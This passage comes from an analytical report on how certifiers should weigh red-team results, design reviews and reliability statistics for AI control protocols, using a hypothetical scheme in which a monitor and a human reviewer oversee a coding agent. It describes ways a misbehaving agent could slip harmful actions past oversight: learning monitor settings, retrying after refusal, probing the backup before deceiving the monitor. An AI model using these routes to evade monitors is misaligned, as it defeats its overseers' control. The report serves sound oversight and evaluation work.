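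The reply settles whether the defects were real, but not how often an attack would succeed in a real election, because neither the code reviewers nor the red teams examined the counties' own procedures, such as having poll workers act in pairs. Blaze and colleagues say the practical threat depends on each county's controls, and they warn that many of the procedures seemed to rely on the software being much more secure than it was. That is a good reason to doubt the procedures, but it isn't a test of them. The code team and the red team worked closely together, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

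The weapon testers faced the same complaint. Officials from one programme told GAO that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Officials from another said it was unrealistic for testers to ask for design details. The test organisations replied that this help makes up for limits that testers face and an enemy does not, such as a short schedule and a small budget.

Those limits were severe. Most of the assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. In one case the testers could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon used it. Test teams generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. GAO concluded that the department probably knew about only a fraction of the vulnerabilities.

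California's rules also worked against its red teams in some ways. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, quotes Bishop's complaint that some documents arrived on 13 July, too late to help the red teams, and that some helpful software never arrived. These machines were so bad that a rushed team could break them, but Schneier worried that somewhat better machines might survive the same four weeks in the next review, and that the state might then announce that they had passed. A vendor who expected this would have a reason to hand over its material late.

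The opposite bias is clearest in security exercises at nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects each plant's security plans, records and equipment, and stages force-on-force exercises, in which a mock assault team tries to reach guarded equipment. A law passed in 2005 required these exercises at each plant at least once every three years. Plant staff know roughly when the attack will come, partly because they need a second set of guards to protect the site during the exercise. An attack that succeeds despite this warning is hard to dismiss as unrealistic, but a successful defense is weaker evidence of how the guards would perform without warning.

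If a red team had an advantage that a real attacker would probably lack, that is a reason to discount its result, but seldom a reason to discard it. Suppose a red team uses a copy of the monitor's settings to get a harmful action through the coding scheme, and the attack always works with the settings and never without them. If a misbehaving agent had a one in ten chance of learning the settings, it would have a one in ten chance of being able to carry out the attack. The company could fairly say that the test overstated the danger tenfold, but a 10 per cent chance may still be far too high.

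To make that adjustment, the certifier has to know which advantages each attack actually used. A red team can record this during testing, or repeat a successful attack without the extra help. Vigna and colleagues provided part of this information by reporting that none of their attacks needed source code. Without that detail, Hart's objection would have been much harder to answer for the Sequoia system.

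### Weak approvals

The California and Department of Defense cases suggest that red teams nearly always find something serious in a system that others trust, but the cases are few and were not chosen at random. Even if the three voting systems had been a random sample of certified systems, finding serious problems in all three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29 per cent. GAO selected its nine programme offices deliberately and says that their results do not generalise. Its finding about the tests draws on broader evidence, but before about 2014 programme offices tried to avoid security assessments, so the tested systems may not have been typical.

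The larger difficulty is that the earlier approvals hardly involved any security review. The Sequoia red team wrote a year later that certification companies had mostly tested whether voting systems worked and whether people could use them (Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues, 2008). Bishop and Wagner (2007) report in *Risks of E-voting* that federal testing repeatedly failed to detect flaws. Blaze wrote that most of the flaws were strikingly banal and had been disturbingly easy to find. The weapon programmes had no cybersecurity requirements, so they thought the tests did not apply to them and had avoided assessment.

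These cases therefore show what a red team adds after a poor review, and it would find less after a careful one. Suppose a system has ten serious defects and a red team finds half of those that remain after review. The red team would find 4.5 on average after an approval process that caught only one defect, but two after a design review that caught six, or fewer if the remaining defects were also hard for attackers to find.

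But a certifier can't assume that the review was careful. The officials who bought the voting machines trusted the federal certificates, and the weapon officials trusted their lists of controls. Suppose a certifier thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a design review was thorough. The chance of a serious remaining defect is 10 per cent if the review was thorough and 90 per cent if it was poor. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26 per cent.

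Of those 26 points, 18 come from the possibility that the review was poor. Red teams also find flaws most easily after a poor review, because it misses things like default passwords. So even a fairly short attack can be worth running as a check on the reviewers. The certifier could get some of the same protection by having a second set of reviewers examine how the first did their work, as California's documentation teams did with the laboratories.

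## How reliable is the review of a design argument?

To judge whether a design review was thorough, a certifier needs some idea of what a thorough review can achieve. Reviewers can do the most when the developer has written a safety case, because they can then check the developer's reasoning as well as the list of controls.

A safety case starts with a claim. For the coding scheme, this could be the earlier claim that the chance of the agent completing a harmful action in the next six months is below one in a thousand. The engineers break this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. The argument explains why the smaller claims together support the large one, and the assumptions are what the engineers take for granted.

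| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every action that could do harm goes through the monitor | A diagram of the environment's connections | The diagram matches the machines |
| The monitor stops 95 per cent of harmful actions | It gave 190 of 200 sample harmful actions a score of 70 or more | The agent's harmful actions would resemble the samples |
| The person on duty refuses 90 per cent of the harmful actions the monitor stops | Records showing that everyone on duty completed a training course | The person has time to read every alert |

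A reviewer can check the argument with arithmetic. The monitor lets 5 per cent of harmful actions through, and the person allows 10 per cent of the other 95 per cent, so a harmful action succeeds 14.5 per cent of the time. That is 145 times the limit in the claim. The claim can be true only if the chance that the agent attempts anything harmful in six months is below 0.001 / 0.145, or about 0.7 per cent.

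Nothing in the safety case supports that figure. A control protocol should also limit harm even if the model misbehaves, and an argument that works only if the model almost certainly behaves well doesn't show that the protocol would do this.

Some AI companies already write arguments in roughly this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about the risk from misaligned models, which act on aims their developer did not intend. It divides several of the claims into sub-claims and then lists limitations. One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has thought of the ways harm could come about. Many safety cases leave that claim unstated, which makes it harder for a reviewer to dispute.

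### What a run would not show

Some flaws are in the reasoning, and people can run the system for months without seeing them.

A specification may omit a requirement. The coding scheme's specification lets the person on duty refuse an action but does not state what happens to the agent afterwards. If the agent carries on, it can try again, and the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.855⁵, or 54 per cent. A functional tester works from the specification and so has no requirement to test here. A red team might notice that it can keep trying, but a team that gets through on its first attempt has no reason to check whether it could try again.

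The engineers may also have left out a harm. Suppose they listed theft of customer data and attacks on other computers, but forgot that the company copies the agent's finished code into its own product. A dangerous flaw in that code could hurt customers months later. A red team told to cause one of the listed harms would not count the flawed code as a successful attack, because its test for success covers only those harms. A reviewer can find the omission by asking what the company does with the agent's code.

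The evidence cited for a claim can also fail to support it. The training records show that people attended a course, but not how often they refuse harmful actions. Running the scheme would give better evidence about those people, but it would not reveal that the company had been relying on an irrelevant document. If they did well in the week of the test, the company might keep using attendance records as its reason for trusting next year's staff.

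### Fallacies in three published safety cases

Real safety cases contain the same kind of mistake. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety cases for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of the researchers separately read the cases and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, then compared notes and agreed on which objections were right.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
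|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay in Switzerland | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing Europe's airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

In the first of these cases, the evidence often had nothing to do with the claim it was meant to support. For example, three of the four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid were only that someone had specified various parts of the training. The whole-airspace case rested on the argument that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. It left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next, and both reviewers caught the omission.

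Both reviewers found the waste case the most convincing. But even that case, which covers at least the next ten million years, assumed that anyone who disturbed the site would have roughly today's technology. Greenwell and colleagues concede that it is hard to see how to avoid this assumption.

The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies they found, or 18 per cent. Part of the disagreement comes from how they counted. The same bad inference appeared fifteen times in the first case, and reviewer A stopped marking it after a few instances while reviewer B marked every one. But even if that inference is counted once, they agreed on only 5 of 31 fallacies, or 16 per cent. Reviewer A, who knew more logic, also found more kinds of fallacy.

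Reviewer B found 5 of the 24 distinct fallacies that reviewer A found, so one careful reader of a safety argument probably misses a lot. Adding a second reader helped a good deal here, but the earlier results on repeated reviews suggest that whatever both readers missed will be harder to find.

The study had only two reviewers. Both were authors who expected to find fallacies, and neither was an expert in air traffic or nuclear waste. They chose these three cases from eight because outsiders could follow them, and both air traffic cases were preliminary. The reviewers judged the arguments rather than the safety of the systems, and a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it contains a fallacy. The flight crews' training, for example, may have been excellent.

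Planting flaws in safety arguments would give a better estimate of how many flaws reviewers miss. Greenwell and colleagues planned a similar study, in which students and engineers would mark which arguments in a set were fallacious, but their paper reports no results from it. The closest figure so far is human auditors' 17 per cent success rate on records of AI research. The rate for safety cases may be higher or lower.

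Thorough reviews are also expensive. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that people review safety arguments by hand, which takes costly expertise. A company under pressure may therefore pay someone to approve its argument without reviewing it properly.

### The Nimrod safety case

Something like that happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel reached a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

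The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find dangers of this kind, and Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Instead, BAE Systems left open more than 40 per cent of the hazards it had listed and left more than 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports.

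The Nimrod case is weak evidence of what a reviewer can find in a safety argument, because the independent reviewer did not read it. It is more useful for showing what a certifier should ask. A certifier who asked only whether an independent expert had approved the argument would have been told yes. Questions about which hazards were still open and what the expert had checked would have been much harder to answer.

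Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The manufacturer had fitted the original duct in about 1969, a later version of the aircraft gained another in about 1979, and the permanent in-flight refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. Years of flying with these dangerous features had not exposed the danger to the people responsible, because a fire could start only if fuel escaped near a part of the duct that could ignite it. Decades of operation gave false reassurance about a hazard that someone could have found by tracing the fuel pipes and ducts on a drawing.

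A red team could have looked for ways to bring fuel and heat together instead of waiting for an accident. But its members would first have needed to think of the hazard, which is much of a reviewer's job.

### Where machine-checked proofs stop

The strongest design arguments are proofs that a computer has checked. Engineers write a specification in a formal language and prove that the program meets it. A proof checker then goes through every step and accepts it only if it follows from earlier ones, whereas a human reader can get tired or skip a page. If red-team testing adds nothing after such a review, a certifier with a good enough proof can skip the testing and save its cost.

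In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with formal proofs of correctness. Each keeps data consistent across several computers, which is hard to get right. The researchers found 16 defects by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers or returned wrong answers, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were meant to provide.

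| Where the defects lay | Number | Nearest equivalent in the coding scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and other programs | 11 | The code that passes the agent's actions to the monitor |
| The specification | 3 | The rule that lets an unanswered action go ahead |
| The tools used to check the proofs | 2 | The script that calculates the monitor's test results |

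None of the 16 defects was in the part that the proofs covered, the rules by which the computers agree with each other. A proof shows that the program does what the specification requires if certain assumptions hold, and the defects broke those assumptions. In Verdi, for example, a server could lose data if it crashed while saving its state to disk. The proof assumed that saving and restoring worked.

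Much more extensive testing of compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, gave a similar result. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they could detect errors without knowing the correct output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown defects, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code without warning at least once.

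One of them was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. The wrong code it produced came from its front end, an early stage of translation that the proof did not yet cover. Two other defects arose because the formal description of PowerPC processors left out a limit on the size of a number in certain instructions. CompCert could therefore satisfy its specification and still produce an invalid instruction, which the next program in the chain rejected.

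The researchers found defects in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler for which they could not find a case of wrong output code, after about six years of processor time spent testing it. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports.

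Running a system therefore tests the assumptions that the argument relies on but doesn't prove. After a good proof, a red team should focus on these assumptions, because attacking the proved part would waste its time. For the coding scheme, the last column of the safety case lists them. The team can look for connections missing from the diagram, write harmful actions unlike the 200 samples, and send the person on duty more alerts than anyone could read.

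Reviewers can use the same list. Fonseca and colleagues found their defects partly by reading, and a reviewer who reads the unproved code or compares the diagram with the machines is also checking an assumption. The red team's advantage is that it can break an assumption without knowing about it. Yang and colleagues' random programs exposed the missing limit on PowerPC instructions even though the tool had no information about the limit.

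Formal proof would also cover much less of the coding scheme than of a compiler. Engineers could perhaps prove that no action runs until it has been scored, but they can't formally specify how the person on duty will behave, and they have no proof that the monitor recognises harm. Most of the scheme's safety case would still depend on ordinary evidence, which reviewers have to judge.

### A review with inside access

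An outside review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found flaws of this kind in part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR did not think the report supported that conclusion. Much of the evidence came from a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out a route to harm, since AI could speed up AI research substantially long before it automated the work completely. METR repeated this objection in an updated review, which took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

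Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations, which indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields. So METR found the argument inadequate by reading it, but some of the missing support came from people running the model. METR also cited the lack of public reports of the model automating such a field. This is weaker evidence, because a lack of counter-evidence counts for little unless somebody has searched hard for it.

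*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a warning threshold in Anthropic's policy. AI progress crosses it when the company sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The trade publication SiliconANGLE quoted the report as saying that the company was less confident of this than before.

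*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version went further, with a central estimate of acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

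In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the warning threshold. The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the evidence justified. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No test of a model would have exposed this problem. METR could see it because it had both versions of the report, much as the Diebold document reviewers needed both sets of security policies.

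METR had far more than the two versions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's time. The staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor was given the chance, so its review relied on records and interviews.

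The review's numbers are uncertain. METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Using one index of benchmark scores, it estimated a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for models from all developers. In early November, Cotra reports, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. So the company agreed that it was at least close to the threshold, but the filing doesn't show whether it had crossed it by July.

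Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings. METR no longer had to trust Anthropic's judgement because it had seen the evidence, but a certifier who reads only the published version has to trust METR's on many points.

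Reviewers don't always get this much access, even when they review the same document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review, also for METR, based solely on the internal version of the August report. With the report alone, a reviewer can find a bad inference or an unlisted harm, but has to trust the company's data. METR reviewed both sections with different levels of access, so a certifier needs to ask what the reviewers of each section saw.

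## How much confidence does an unsuccessful attack campaign justify?

Suppose the coding scheme passes its design review, and a red team then attacks it for three weeks without getting any harmful action through. Either the scheme has no serious defect, or it has one and the team missed it. Using Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, the certifier weighs each explanation by how likely it was before the campaign and how likely a clean result would be if it were true.

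Suppose that after design review, a scheme has a 60 per cent chance of having no serious defect, and that a red team would find a serious defect 70 per cent of the time if there were one. Out of 100 such schemes, 60 have no serious defect, and the team finds none in them. It finds defects in 28 of the other 40 schemes and misses them in 12. The team therefore finds nothing in 72 schemes, 60 of which have no serious defect, so an unsuccessful campaign raises confidence from 60 to about 83 per cent. If the team would find a defect only 30 per cent of the time, it misses 28 of the 40, and confidence rises to 60/88, or about 68 per cent.

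In general, let r be the chance after review that no serious defect exists, and d the chance that the campaign would find a serious defect if there were one:

confidence after a clean campaign = r / (r + (1 − r) × (1 − d))

| Confidence after review (r) | d = 30% | d = 70% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 45% | 71% |
| 60% | 68% | 83% | 94% |
| 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

A campaign that finds no serious defects can't justify much confidence in a scheme that did badly in review. If the review left only a 20 per cent chance that the scheme had no serious defect, then even after a clean campaign by a team that finds nine in ten such defects, there is a 29 per cent chance that one remains.

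The certifier also has to consider that the team might succeed. Before the 70 per cent campaign begins, there is a 28 per cent chance of this, and it would reduce confidence in the unrepaired scheme to zero. Averaged over both outcomes, confidence is still 60 per cent, so a company can't expect to gain confidence just by hiring a red team. If everyone knows beforehand that a team is too weak or too rushed to find anything, its failure to find a flaw shouldn't reassure anyone.

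### Which detection chance to use

The value of d must be the chance of finding a serious defect that survived the review. In the earlier example, the red teams on the live system and on a clean copy each found 50 per cent of the defects in an unreviewed scheme. Of the defects the review had missed, the live-system team found 65 per cent and the clean-copy team found 35 per cent. If serious defects follow the same pattern, a certifier who uses 50 per cent for both teams would be 75 per cent confident in both cases, when the correct figures are 81 per cent for the live system and 70 per cent for the clean copy.

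The team's estimate of d is a poor guide, since functional testers' guesses about their success did not correlate with their results. Planting defects gives a better estimate, but a small sample leaves a wide range. In the invented exercise where the red team found 9 of the 11 planted defects that reviewers had missed, the interval for d ran from 48 to 98 per cent. If confidence was 60 per cent before the campaign, finding no defects could raise it to anywhere from 74 to 99 per cent.

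A second campaign helps less than the formula suggests. Two independent campaigns with d at 70 per cent would raise confidence to 94 per cent. But suppose that 20 per cent of the serious defects that survive review can't be found by any three-week campaign, perhaps because they appear only after the agent has run for months. Then confidence can't exceed 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88 per cent, however many such campaigns the company runs.

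### Counting clean trials

Sometimes the certifier needs a failure rate instead of a yes-or-no answer about defects. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the certifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This upper bound is about 1 per cent after 300 such trials and about 0.01 per cent after 30,000.

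Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1 per cent would pass all 300 trials only one time in twenty. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

What counts as one trial matters a great deal. The engineers claimed that the agent has less than a one in a thousand chance of completing a harmful action in six months. To support that by watching the scheme in use, the company would need 3,000 six-month periods without a completed harmful action, or 1,500 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take a year and a half.

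Two papers from 1993 show how severe this limit is. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for some time without failing. They showed that this observer should give even odds that the program will run for the same length of time again without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a test that lasts a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

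A billion hours can be a reasonable target. Civil aviation asks for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from each critical system. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

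Repairing defects during testing doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose only 3.7-fold. Defects that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later defects take longer to find, and repairing them improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in another program and found that testers would need about 340,000 years to encounter the last defect they had to remove.

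Because a repair can introduce a new defect, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to become confident in a repair except by running the repaired program for a long time without failure. So if a red team breaks the coding scheme and the company changes it, the earlier trials without a successful attack count for less, and a cautious certifier would restart the count.

Running tests faster than real use helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they could support the one-in-a-billion figure in about 16 months. The coding company could replay thousands of recorded actions through the monitor in minutes. But the person on duty can't go faster. At two minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 100 hours, and someone reading alerts for that long is no longer working under normal conditions.

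Modest claims may still be justified. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think testing can give strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Even so, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

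Supporting a claim that fewer than one in a thousand harmful attempts succeed would take only 3,000 trials with no successful attack. The difficulty for a red team is running the kind of trials the claim requires.

### Why 300 failed attacks are not 300 trials

For testing to be statistically valid in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, each test case must be as likely to appear in testing as in real operation, and the oracle must be sound. A company can come close to this for accidents by drawing a random sample of the agent's ordinary actions and counting how many do harm. But nobody knows how likely each deliberate attack is, and the attacker can change those likelihoods by choosing a different attack.

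Attempts by one team also depend on each other. Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts, consisting of thirty variations on each of ten ideas, and all the variations of an idea succeed or fail together. The team has really run ten trials, so the 95 per cent bound is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Even this bound applies only to the next idea from the same team. Someone with a different background may think of an eleventh idea that works every time, and would then use only that idea.

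Even if red-team attacks are harder than anything the scheme will meet in ordinary use, stopping them may not show that it will stop easier ones. Mechanical engineers can infer that a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold one, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. Specific combinations of events cause its failures, and there may be no single measure of stress. The coding scheme could stop every ingenious attack in a three-week campaign and still let a crude one through on a busy afternoon, when nobody answers the alert within ten minutes.

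### What a clean campaign does support

A claim is more defensible if it specifies who the attackers were and what they had to work with, as in "Four experienced testers with the source code and the live settings failed in 200 hours." That result depends on the testers as well as the scheme, so the certifier can then ask how those testers compare with the attackers that the scheme is likely to face.

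Access that a real attacker would lack is a reason to discount a red team's success, as in the dispute over California's red teams, but it makes a failure stronger evidence of security because d is higher. A team that fails without the code or the settings may have failed only because three weeks was too short to work them out.

The time since the last finding roughly indicates how far returns have diminished. Suppose the team's only success came at hour 50, the company repaired the defect, and the remaining 150 hours produced nothing. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, the same team working in the same way has an even chance of going another 150 hours without success. Its chance of going another 1,500 hours without success is 150 / (150 + 1,500), or about 9 per cent, so an attacker willing to spend ten times as long would probably succeed.

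That calculation is too pessimistic for a scheme with a good design argument. It assumes we know nothing about the scheme beforehand and ignores the possibility that no successful attack exists, so it implies that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. It also assumes a constant rate of success per hour, although attackers learn as they work and eventually run out of ideas.

AI attackers make some of the statistics usable again, because a company can reset the scheme and run the same model against it many times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this with simulated networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on AISI's network The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a certifier who ran the model once would see the attack fail 70 per cent of the time, but ten independent runs would all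 fail only about 3 per cent of the time.

If a model failed in all 30 independent runs, its success rate per run would be below about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The 3/n rule is valid here because each run repeats the same trial. The bound applies only to that model with those instructions and that budget.

### Combining a design argument with test results

Littlewood and Rushby combined the two kinds of evidence by using each for a different purpose. One of them had helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to argue convincingly that it has no defects. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so such an argument might be possible.

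Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails when the plant needs it. Let pB be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. If B is perfect, the plant shuts down whatever A does. The pair can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives:

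chance that both fail ≤ pA × pB

Multiplying failure rates normally ignores the covariance between them, as in the earlier model of reviewers and testers. That problem doesn't arise here because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the situation. Once pA and pB are known, a failure of A on a particular day is no evidence about whether B has a defect.

In practice nobody knows pA and pB, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that the two systems share a flaw, and assume that the pair is then certain to fail:

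chance that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for pA from testing, and 1 in 100 for pB from analysis of the design. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. If both pA and pB were 1 in 10,000, the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, better testing and better proofs hardly reduce the total, because most of the remaining risk is that people misunderstood what the system had to do.

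Littlewood and Rushby describe an example, an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 while its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft relied on the healthier one, but that computer's commands never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer used its readings only if both control computers had failed. The backup was useless because its designers had relied on the same wrong idea of what makes a computer healthy.

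For the coding scheme, A could be the monitor and the person on duty, who together let 14.5 per cent of harmful actions through. B could be a short program that refuses any connection out of the isolated environment. If the aim is to stop customer data being sent outside, and reviewers put the chance that the program is imperfect at 1 per cent, the bound falls from 14.5 to 0.145 per cent per attempt. Allowing 0.1 per cent for a shared flaw, such as a connection missing from the diagram, raises it to about 0.245 per cent.

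### Reasoning from the least favourable beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the certifier to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can do honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two judgements. It then uses the full set of probabilities that fits those judgements and gives the most pessimistic result.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) applied this idea to the two-system problem in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent sure that pB is, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how to revise a cautious estimate for such a pair after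 a number of demands without failure.

The same reasoning works for a single scheme. Suppose the reviewers estimate only the chance that the scheme never fails, and it then gets through a number of independent, representative trials without a failure. The table gives the highest chance of failure on the next trial that is consistent with their estimate.

| Chance after review that the scheme never fails | No trials | 300 clean trials | 3,000 clean trials |
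|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1 in 420 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 76,000 |

In the 60 per cent row, the worst case after 300 trials is a defect that causes a failure about once in 250 trials. A more frequent failure would probably have shown up already, and a rarer one would do less harm.

A useful bound on the chance of failure needs both review and testing. With a 60 per cent chance that the scheme is perfect and no trials, the chance of failure is 40 per cent in the worst case. If the assessor gives perfection no chance at all, trials provide no useful bound, because in the worst case the assessor was certain beforehand that the scheme nearly always fails and puts every clean trial down to luck. Raising the chance of perfection from 60 to 90 per cent through review has about the same effect as running five times as many trials.

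### Do the assumptions hold against an attacker?

The weakest assumption for a red team is that its trials are representative. The last table applies to accidents or to repeated runs by one specified AI attacker. For an ordinary campaign, the certifier has to use the first table and estimate d.

Littlewood and Rushby's formula also covers only a single demand, but an attacker can try again. The monitor and the person let through at least one of five independent attempts 54 per cent of the time, and at least one of fifty almost always. Leaving C aside, the bound for the coding scheme rises from 0.145 per cent for one attempt to 0.54 per cent for five and about 1 per cent for fifty. At fifty attempts, the monitor adds almost no protection, and the scheme relies on the 99 per cent chance that the short program is perfect. A good argument that a simple component is perfect can therefore provide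 more assurance against a persistent attacker than a good test score for a complicated component.

An attacker who knows about a defect in B can also choose when to act. The formula relies on A's failures being independent of whether B is perfect. That may be true of faults in a reactor, but a misbehaving agent might test B first and put its effort into deceiving A only if it finds a way past B. The certifier would then need pA for an agent that has already found one, which could be much higher than 14.5 per cent.

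Estimates of the chance that a program is perfect are also hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, though they consider a chance of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for formally verified software. A formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives the chance that a method will succeed again as (n + 1) / (n + 2), if the assessor knows only that it succeeded in all n earlier projects. To reach 99 per cent from its record alone, a company would need 98 earlier programs without a defect. The three formally proved distributed systems discussed earlier all had defects outside the proved part. A 1 per cent chance of imperfection is plausible only for something very small.

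*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* addresses this gap by using operating experience with earlier, similar systems. Few companies have run a control protocol long enough to have such experience.

A single number may also not be enough to represent shared doubts. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a case where B is "quasi-perfect", meaning its failure rate is too small to matter in practice. Even then, an assessor's beliefs about A and B can depend on each other. If a red team beats the monitor because its developers misunderstood the task, the certifier should worry about the short program too, especially if the same people wrote it.

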